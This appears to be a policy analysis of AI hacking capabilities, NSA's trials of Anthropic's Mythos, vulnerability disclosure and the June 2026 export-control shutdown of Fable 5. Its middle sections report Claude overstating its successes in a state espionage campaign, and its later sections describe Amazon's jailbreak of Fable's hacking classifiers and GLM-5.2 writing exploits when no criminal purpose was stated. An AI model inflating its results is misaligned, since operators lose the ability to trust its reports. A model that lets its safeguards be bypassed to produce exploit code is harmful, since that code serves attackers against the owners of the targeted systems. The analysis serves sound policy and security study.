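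In July 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. Its internal tests had put the gap at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even then, so the gap on that test must have been more than seven months. AISI gives its cyber ranges less weight in this comparison because it has only a few of them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan.

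AISI warned that the gap of 4 to 7 months, which is based on past models, does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Adding the gap to Mythos Preview's announcement in April, which would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November, is therefore not a reliable forecast. The first evidence was mixed. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in July, a little over three months after Mythos Preview, but it scored only 32 per cent on ExploitBench, as TechInformed reported. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. Whether China had nearly reached the level of Mythos by then depends on which test is used.

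The leading Chinese model also changes quickly, so an analyst who follows only one company could easily miss it. CAISI judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the leader in November 2025. GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it in hacking a month later.

A weaker open-weight model can be a greater threat than a stronger closed one because it is much easier to obtain. AISI estimated that a full run on "The Last Ones" would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.6 at the developers' advertised prices. Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit without a stated criminal purpose.

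The three-link calculation shows how access to a model can matter more than the model's skill. Suppose a criminal group has a 10 per cent chance of getting unrestricted use of a closed model that would succeed 60 per cent of the time, and a 95 per cent chance of running an open model that would succeed 30 per cent of the time. If the group has a 50 per cent chance of being willing to use each model, the chance of a successful attack is 3 per cent with the closed model and about 14 per cent with the open one.

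### Models that outsiders cannot test

A foreign state's hackers can download public models too, so tests of those models show the minimum the state can do, but not the maximum. Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to announce it, but a Chinese company or ministry could keep such a model secret.

A state can also improve a public model privately. IAPS relays a warning that China's cyber ranges, where hackers practise attacks on critical infrastructure, could supply training data about which routes and tactics work. It adds that, since late 2024, models much smaller than the leading ones have completed some cyber ranges when given suitable tools. A poor score in a public test may therefore understate what the same model can do inside a military unit's own software. A government with enough computing power might even find flaws in a target's systems on demand instead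 of stockpiling them.

Evidence about secret models has to come from traditional intelligence work. Chip purchases, unusual electricity use, recruitment, human sources and the traces left by attacks could all help, but most of these clues are ambiguous. A sudden run of zero-day exploits in one country's operations might mean that it has a new model, or only that it has hired more people. An analyst who has only tests of public models can therefore be fairly confident about the minimum a rival can do, but should have low confidence in any claim about the maximum.

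### How agencies have worded the threat

The most testable public judgement comes from Britain. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, uses a term from the official likelihood scale in almost every forecast.

| NCSC judgement, May 2025 | Likelihood | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will improve attackers' ability to exploit known flaws, so attacks on unpatched systems will increase | Almost certain | Exploitation now follows disclosure faster, but AI's share in this is unknown |
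| The most significant development will come from AI that helps find and exploit flaws | Highly likely | Anthropic and OpenAI reported large advances in exactly these skills |
| Critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences do not improve | Realistic possibility | Hard to check without a measure of how far defences improved |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks will be developed | Unlikely | Models have completed simulated attacks on their own |
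| Everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 | Remote chance | Developers have restricted some of the strongest models to selected organisations |

NCSC says its assessors combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. It cites none of these sources in the public version and gives no confidence levels. Readers can compare the forecasts with later events but cannot check the reasoning.

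The forecast about full automation looks the weakest, though it is hard to call it wrong. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" without help, and in December 2026 UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved a harder range. But NCSC did not define an "advanced" attack, "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year, and nobody was defending the simulated networks. Even when forecasters are good, about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" on the British scale should happen. NCSC was less careful in its next sentence, which said without any likelihood term that skilled hackers would need to stay involved.

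An "almost certain" forecast can be just as hard to grade. In January 2024 the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. That period is over, but a rise in attacks would not prove the forecast right, because wars, new criminal gangs and better reporting also change the count. IAPS has proposed a federal bureau of cyber statistics, partly to find out whether AI's new abilities lead to more incidents. Without such figures, nobody can properly confirm or refute the 2024 judgement.

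The American assessment of March 2026 is much vaguer. It says AI has the "potential" to influence offensive and defensive cyber operations, but gives no likelihood, confidence level or evidence. Its separate section on cyber threats, which covers China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, does not mention AI. The National Interest (2026) praised the assessment's view of the cyber landscape but complained that it hedged on specific operations already under way. The public version may be the least specific one, since ODNI offered policymakers more information in a classified setting.

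In her prepared testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Gabbard went a little further, saying that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats. Her example was an extortion operation in August 2025 in which unnamed hackers used an AI tool against government, health, emergency and religious bodies. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes this operation as "China-run", but she named no country in the prepared text. She may have added the detail when she spoke, or the reporter may have confused the case with a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported three months later. An analyst who cited only the article would be accusing China without support from the written testimony.

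The assessment was meant mainly to cover the following year and was based on information available up to 14 March. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 24 days later. The announcement did not contradict the assessment's passage on AI and hacking, but only because that passage had predicted so little.

A joint warning from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies was far more urgent. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a notice from Australia's signals intelligence agency, dates it to 22 June. The agencies' heads, including officials from NSA, CISA and NCSC, told business leaders that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They gave no probability, confidence level or evidence. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* notes that they cited no classified sources and that much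 of their case matched what outside experts had been saying for months.

It is unclear what was months away. CyberScoop took the agencies to mean that advanced hacking models would become widely available to the public within the year. In ASD's notice, "months, not years" describes how quickly assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI, although the agencies had not mentioned China.

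If the claim was that models would soon become much better at hacking, it has held up well. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where the best model in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 had scored 57 per cent. The claim that AI would transform real attacks is harder to check, for the same reason that NCSC's older forecasts are. The agencies advised companies to patch faster, disconnect systems that do not need to be online and replace unsupported software. This advice would be sensible even if the transformation took years.

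Vague wording makes changes of judgement hard to follow, though it may be acceptable in a call to action. NCSC called fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" thirteen months before its chief executive signed the statement, and the signatories did not say whether that judgement still stood. American analysts must explain changes of judgement in their reports, though that rule presumably does not apply to a public appeal by agency heads.

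### Evidence from real attacks

Analysts can learn things from real attacks that they cannot learn from tests. If a group has broken into a ministry with a model's help, analysts know that it obtained the model, chose to use it and got past the ministry's defences.

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and said that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By Anthropic's account, the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The company admitted that Claude had exaggerated its successes, for instance by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Some security researchers were sceptical and complained that Anthropic had not published technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let others confirm its account.

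The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. If it counts actions, thousands of routine scans may outweigh the few human decisions that mattered. The attribution also needs care, since a developer can see what users type into its service but not who employs them. The case advertised a powerful product and alert monitoring, but it also embarrassed the company because its safeguards had failed. These mixed interests make the misuse itself more credible than the percentage.

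If the account is broadly right, tests in which a model works alone can miss what it can do with human help. Any Claude model available in 2025 was older than Opus 4.6, which never finished the simulated attack "The Last Ones". A model that could not complete a simulated attack by itself apparently did much of the work in a real one, because people did the rest.

A second case suggests that AI can also help a much smaller attacker. According to IAPS, one person reportedly used AI to attack nine Mexican government organisations in early 2026. In under two months, the attacker got into hundreds of internal servers and took hundreds of millions of citizen records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include several records for many of them. However, nobody knows what the attacker would have managed without AI, or how well the organisations had protected their servers.

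Known cases are also a biased sample. A company that runs a closed model can search its own logs for misuse, but nobody sees what a hacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. The public record will therefore overrepresent attacks with American models. A lack of reported attacks with open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro is weak evidence that hackers don't use them. Analysts also cannot work out a success rate from known attacks, because victims may never notice the failed ones.

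A confirmed case changes the estimate most for the group responsible. If the criminal group in the earlier example had already used a model against one bank and was preparing to attack another, the analyst could set the first two numbers close to 1. The product would rise from 0.24 to about 0.6, and the wording would change from "unlikely" to "likely". If the developer then closed the group's accounts, the first number would fall, unless an open-weight model was good enough to replace the one the group had lost.

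## Adopting a tested model for defence and espionage

When an agency assesses how much a model would help a hostile group, it also learns a good deal about how much the model would help the agency itself. If a model can take over a simulated company network, the NSA staff who defend military networks learn what they may face, and the staff who break into foreign networks learn of a tool they might want. NSA can even be more certain of the model's usefulness to itself than of the threat, because analysts have to guess whether a criminal group can get the model and wants to use it, whereas NSA knows its own access and intentions. It still has to find out whether the model works against real defences, which it can test on its own side's networks.

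### NSA's trials of Mythos

Almost all public information about these trials comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. On 19 April 2026, twelve days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that NSA was using the model. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* lists the agency as one of 40 organisations with access. NSA used Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software, compared it with its other tools, and was reportedly impressed by its speed. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* gives the sequence as NSA's own systems, then Microsoft's products, then offensive operations.

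Accounts of the offensive work differ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* and TechRepublic summarise the same Financial Times report, but The Decoder says NSA is using the model for such operations, while TechRepublic says it is exploring the idea. The New York Times later reported, according to Defense One, that current and former officials said NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to judge how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

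An agency could make that judgement by running the model on copies of the software its targets use, letting it study data that NSA had already collected, or having it probe the live networks. Only the last would risk alerting the target. The officials' account, as relayed, doesn't specify the method, and none of these reports identifies a foreign network that NSA entered with the model's help.

Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told The Economist that NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, had said Mythos broke into almost all of "our" classified systems in hours. Garattoni's *Mythos conseguiu invadir "quase todos" os sistemas da NSA* repeats the claim and suggests that this happened in a red-team exercise, like the one a US official described elsewhere. The two accounts may well concern the same exercise, so they should not count as independent confirmation. Neither specifies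 how many systems were involved, what access the testers started with, or whether anyone was defending the systems.

Rudd has clear authority to look for such weaknesses and get them fixed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes NSA's director the "National Manager" for national security systems. He may examine another agency's systems after telling its chief information officer. If he finds a substantial threat, he may order the agency's head to take any lawful action to protect the system. A flaw found by a model could therefore lead to a binding order within a week.

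The civilian side started later. Two sources told Axios that CISA, which helps banks and power plants defend themselves, had no access to Mythos Preview in April, although some other government agencies did (*Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). An agency that handles both defence and espionage was already trying the model out.

### Approving a model for classified work

A hacking test shows whether a model is capable, but before an agency lets the model work on classified systems, it also has to decide whether the model is reliable, secure and lawful to use there. The White House's June memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. A model that finishes a task in 3 of 10 attempts has shown that it can do the task, but a network's owner also cares about what happened in the other seven.

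Rare mistakes matter more as use grows. Suppose that a model takes 1,000 actions in each run on a military network, and that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking something. These numbers are invented. The chance of at least one breakage is:

- in one run, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10;
- in fifty runs, 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

An evaluator who records only whether the model reached its goal would never notice the damage.

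ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed three days before the Biden administration left office, contains the main public rules on how American intelligence agencies approve and use AI. Each agency must have a process for deciding whether a model suits a particular use, so approving a model to search the agency's own software for flaws would not automatically approve it for planning an intrusion abroad. Agencies must also audit their models periodically, list them in a shared registry and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance, which a supplier's update could cause.

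ODNI exempts tests that an agency runs to decide whether to buy a model, as long as the agency does not otherwise use the model in its operations. Without this exemption, an agency would need to complete much of the approval process just to learn whether the model was worth approving. But a trial can gradually become an operation. If NSA runs Mythos on a copy of software used in Chinese networks, to compare it with a rival product, the exemption plausibly applies. If an NSA hacker then uses a flaw found in that trial to break into a Chinese network, the exemption presumably no longer applies. It is not public whether NSA relied on the exemption for its experiments.

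A second exemption may cover some of the defensive work. ODNI's rules do not apply to AI that an agency gets from its parent department if the agency neither uses it for intelligence purposes nor hosts it on intelligence networks. NSA belongs to the defence department, so a departmental tool for checking ordinary military networks could fall outside the rules.

Under the security rules, each agency's chief AI officer must judge whether a model could reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, staff must by default classify all its output at the level of the most highly classified data it has been exposed to. Exposure to a single top-secret file could therefore make even the model's summary of a newspaper article top secret, unless existing guidance justified a lower marking. This gives agencies a reason to keep separate copies of a model for separate projects.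 They must also run each model on systems cleared for the capabilities the model reveals, so a copy adapted to attack one foreign system may need as much protection as the plan for the attack.

NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that the use of AI "will always require that human to double-, triple-check" compliance with the law, according to Defense One. ODNI likewise holds staff responsible for decisions they reach with a model's help and requires that they be able to challenge or reject its findings. A lawyer can realistically approve the target and the permitted methods beforehand and inspect the results afterwards, but there are too many commands in between to read them all. NSA has not explained publicly how it will check those commands.

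It is also unclear to outsiders which of ODNI's restrictions on AI use still apply. ODNI based them, and its minimum safeguards, on the Biden-era memorandum NSM-25 and a companion framework. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and ordered a new policy for national security systems within 90 days, by early September. No revised ICD 505 appears to be public.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 called NSM-25 outdated and said it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". According to GovExec (2026), NSPM-11 reflects a growing view in the White House that security agencies adopt frontier AI too slowly. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum offers little detail on how agencies should protect civil liberties. EPIC is right about the public text, though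 the classified annex or the new policy may contain more.

### The equities process and the clearinghouse

When NSA finds a zero-day, with or without a model, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. "Equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. Under the version the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a board that includes officials from the spy agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. The board considers how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the government could gain by exploiting it. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year.

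Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that some of NSA's own hackers considered certain flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. NSA's stockpile of flaws used to be small. In 2016 Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated from interviews, public documents and budget information that it contained only dozens (Fortune, 2016). Most of his audience at a hacker conference had guessed hundreds.

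AI models now flag possible software flaws by the thousand. Six weeks after Anthropic began its initiative to secure critical software, the company said that researchers and partners had found more than 23,000 flaws in over 1,000 open-source projects (Cimpanu, 2026, *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*). Business Standard reported that by early June the company had counted 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software. Some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic treats its models' findings as candidates that people have to check, and has engaged six outside security firms to help.

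A private company and its partners found these flaws, so the equities process does not cover them, but the NSA could face similar numbers if it used such a model on a large scale. A board that spent one hour on each of 6,202 flaws would need about three years of 40-hour weeks. It would do better to disclose most flaws automatically and discuss only those that an agency asks to keep secret. Whoever sorts the flaws first, probably the agency that found them, would then hold much of the power.

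Deciding which flaws to keep is harder when attackers can combine them. If an attack needs one flaw in a browser and another in its sandbox, a board that reviews them months apart could keep the first as harmless and never consider what the two can do together. Healey and Daniel argue that the government must change how it makes these decisions because of the coming surge in discovered flaws.

Executive Order 14409 created a separate "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury had until 2 July to form it, in consultation with NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate who scans which software, confirm reported flaws, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. Good coordination would spare volunteers who maintain free software from getting the same report from several companies.

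The order does not mention the equities process, so it leaves open whether NSA must tell the clearinghouse about flaws it finds with its own models, and whether NSA may use a flaw that a company has reported to the clearinghouse before it is patched. No public evidence suggests that NSA has done so, but a company that feared it would have a reason not to join. In July NSA joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in issuing advice on how organisations should handle flaws that outside researchers report to them (NSA, 2026). The advice supports disclosure by others but does not cover flaws that NSA finds itself.

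### Whether to keep a flaw or disclose it

The main argument for keeping some software flaws secret is that an agency can use them to gather intelligence. Analysts may need a hostile group's messages to find out whether it plans to attack a bank, and hacking a server may be the only way to get them. The agency may lose that access once the software's maker issues a patch and the group installs it.

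Disclosure can also help attackers before it helps defenders. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes research by Google on a flaw that an AI agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of public disclosure, and five more did so within seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits faster. An organisation that takes a month to patch might have been safer, for a while, if nobody had announced the flaw.

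The rarity of attacks on disclosed flaws is a weak argument for keeping flaws secret. Google observed exploitation of only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, so repairing one chosen at random will rarely prevent an attack. But NSA would keep the flaws that give dependable access to important systems, and other attackers want those too. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine from a distance, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google attributes the difference largely to where researchers point their AI tools, but an intelligence agency would presumably point its tools at serious targets as well.

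Disclosure makes most sense when someone else is likely to find the same flaw. If outsiders have a 1 per cent chance of finding it each month, it has an 89 per cent chance of staying secret for a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 10 per cent, that falls to 28 per cent. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable figure for flaws that models find. But the chance of outsiders finding a given flaw has probably risen. Anthropic opened Mythos to about 150 more organisations in June, and Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* reports that the best open models are less than a year behind the leading systems.

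Secret flaws can also leak. In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals and companies around the world using an exploit that researchers traced to NSA. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many victims had not installed it. The Microsoft products that NSA has searched for flaws using Mythos are used in American government offices, banks and hospitals as well as foreign ones.

An abundance of software flaws could favour either disclosure or retention. An agency that can soon find another flaw gives up less by disclosing the one it has. But if defenders use similar models to remove the easy flaws, those that remain will be scarcer and more valuable. Disclosure is probably the better default for software that both sides depend on, because of the higher chance that someone else will find the same flaw. Retention is easier to defend for equipment that only a rival's military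 uses, because a patch would protect almost no one else.

### Dependence on Anthropic

The NSA obtained Mythos from Anthropic while its parent, the defence department, was trying to shut the company out. Anthropic wanted to keep Claude from being used for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and it refused to relax some of its limits. In February 2026 the department moved to cut ties with Anthropic and make its vendors do the same. It labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a term that normally suggests an enemy might tamper with a product. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the department's action.

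The dispute ended a $200 million contract. TechRepublic reports that Anthropic pulled out of it, while The Decoder reports that the department was trying to remove the company from contracts. The department then signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The NSA's work with Anthropic was exempt from the ban, according to The Decoder. Axios noted that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. These positions are consistent if the department is more worried about the company's conditions than about its software. But the exemption suggests that officials thought the model was too useful to give up over a principle.

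Both sides of the underlying dispute have some merit. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which lawful missions its forces carry out, and a commander can't base plans on a tool that its maker might switch off. But a supplier is normally free to choose what it sells, and its limits may stop an abuse that an agency's internal checks miss. If suppliers can no longer impose limits, those internal checks matter more, and the uncertainty about ICD 505 becomes more serious.

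The White House sided with the department in NSPM-11. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for purposes such as testing, sharing threat intelligence or an urgent mission, and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum names no company, but such a waiver would fit NSA's arrangement with Anthropic.

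These rules guard against a supplier withdrawing its product. Soon afterwards, parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of an export dispute between Anthropic and the administration. A stricter contract with Anthropic would not have prevented this, because a government restriction caused the interruption. Those parts of NSA later regained access, but how much work NSA lost in the meantime is not public.

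The White House wants agencies to adopt models from several vendors quickly, which would reduce the damage if one became unavailable. But models have different strengths. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on one set of hacking puzzles and did worse on ExploitBench, so an agency that switched could gain some skills and lose others. It would also have to repeat its tests and adapt its tools. NSA had Anthropic engineers on site for this work. A vendor can't withdraw an open-weight model that runs on the agency's own computers, but such models are usually weaker. The most dependable arrangement is probably to keep two or three models in regular use, which means paying for all of them.

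### How a rival may interpret adoption

A state that arms itself for protection can make its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too and everyone ends up worse off. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. It is worst when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and a model that finds software flaws is an extreme case. Chinese officials who read that NSA has Mythos cannot see whether the agency's staff are repairing American networks or preparing to enter Chinese ones. The press reports indicate that NSA is at least testing the model for both.

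Even an intrusion can have a defensive purpose. The NSA might break into a Chinese network to learn which American power companies Chinese hackers are targeting. The same access could let the NSA damage the network in a war, and a Chinese engineer who discovers the intrusion has to guess whether it is meant for defence or attack.

Public evidence shows that the Chinese and American governments have each suspected the other of hacking to prepare for sabotage. In August 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused the NSA of hacking China's National Time Service Center and placing tools there for possible large-scale sabotage, according to Global Times' *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*. In 2023 American officials said that China had entered military transport, water and power networks, potentially to sabotage an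 American response to an invasion of Taiwan, according to The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*. The officials argued that the intrusions had no legitimate purpose.

AI has begun to appear in these readings. Rudd reportedly plans five new organisations within NSA, including one for AI and one for China, all due to be fully operational in mid-January 2027. Grumaz (2026) adds in *NSA se reinventează pentru războiul digital* that Rudd intends to revive Tailored Access Operations, the agency's former elite hacking unit, with a larger budget. Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University, told Global Times that such changes could mean more American hacking of China, but he warned against treating them as evidence that an attack had begun. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its article is better evidence of what Beijing wants others to hear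 than of what Chinese officials believe.

The claim that NSA's adoption of Mythos will drive China to hack more, or to adopt such models sooner, is still only a theory. China had reasons to do both anyway. The FBI dates one Chinese operation against American networks to 2018, long before any model could do this work. Diario de Cuyo's *China habría hackeado varias agencias de Estados Unidos*, citing the New York Times, reports that US officials said in late 2026 that China-linked hackers were very probably behind several intrusions into government systems in which the attackers used an AI tool called Artex. China rejects such accusations. If the officials are right, the two states may have adopted useful AI tools at about the same time, without either reacting to the other. Some of the suspicion is also well founded, since Trump said in a television interview that each country spies on the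 other.

Disclosing software flaws is one of the few ways an agency could show defensive intent. When NSA reports a flaw and the maker patches it, Chinese users become safer too, and anyone can check that the patch exists. But China still could not tell how many flaws NSA had kept secret.

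## Restricting a model because of an assessment

A government can also respond to a capability assessment by restricting who can use the model. The Trump administration did this twice in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline worldwide. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to only a few organisations at first. Officials have not published the assessment behind either decision. Outsiders know the officials' reasons mainly from the companies, reporters' unnamed sources and one congressional hearing.

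### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards before the launch.

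Anthropic's relations with the White House were already tense. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic cut off its access without needing the threat.

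On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person who said that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). What those companies reported is not public.

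On Friday morning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the White House chief of staff met to discuss the model. At about 1 pm, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain. In three calls, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the jailbreak was too limited to matter. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. A script that the programmer Simon Willison was using to query Fable about once a minute recorded its first failure at 9:59 pm (Willison, 2026).

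Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use the models, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted Fable withdrawn from Americans too. That is plausible, since they had spent the day asking for Fable to be withdrawn from everyone.

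On 26 June Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable for about 19 days.

### What the jailbreak proved

Amazon's report is not public either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

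Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic chose her, so she is not a fully independent reviewer, but nobody in government has publicly answered her on the details.

The administration described a much more serious problem. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico (Cai and Haslett) that NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". This is the only public evidence of an intelligence agency's assessment in the case. NSA apparently had less than a day to review the findings, and nobody has disclosed what it checked.

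Both sides seem to accept that the jailbreak worked, but they disagree about what it implied. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range, and it says no tester had found a universal one for Fable. It also sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it thinks Amazon bypassed only that margin. Officials could reply that a Mythos-level model lay behind those safeguards and that one successful bypass makes a worse one more likely. To settle this, NSA would have had to go beyond repeating Amazon's demonstration and find out whether the method, or a variation on it, could make Fable do something dangerous that other models cannot.

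Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning went against its own financial interest. This makes it more credible that Amazon's staff were worried, but not that they judged the danger correctly.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old safeguards, which had prompted the order, and its improved ones, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its findings.

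The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the restrictions. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Evidence for that suspicion would come from counterintelligence work, and no test of Fable could confirm or refute it. A senior official also told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had lost it the government's trust.

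### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the controls were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

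Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. It is a poor fit for an order that also covered British hospitals and Canadian banks, and he identified no military intelligence use. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

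Neither establishes that someone who types a question into Fable receives an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are clearly technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign staff, some of whom it might need to fix the problem.
- Certain outputs, such as instructions for a cyber weapon, may count as controlled technology. This could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop those outputs.
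- Mere use of the model looks more like cloud computing, which Commerce has traditionally treated as a service outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law did.

Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review counters with the export rules for ordinary software. Releasing source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but releasing the finished program does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

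On 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible. The Harvard Law Review, which had access to the letter's text, found the legal basis novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and no court ruling on the government's authority appears to be public.

Critics also objected to the procedure. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said that it did not need their review. On 18 June, two House Democrats and two House Republicans had written to Lutnick to ask who had done the technical evaluation, whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and what it would take to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). There appears to be no public reply.

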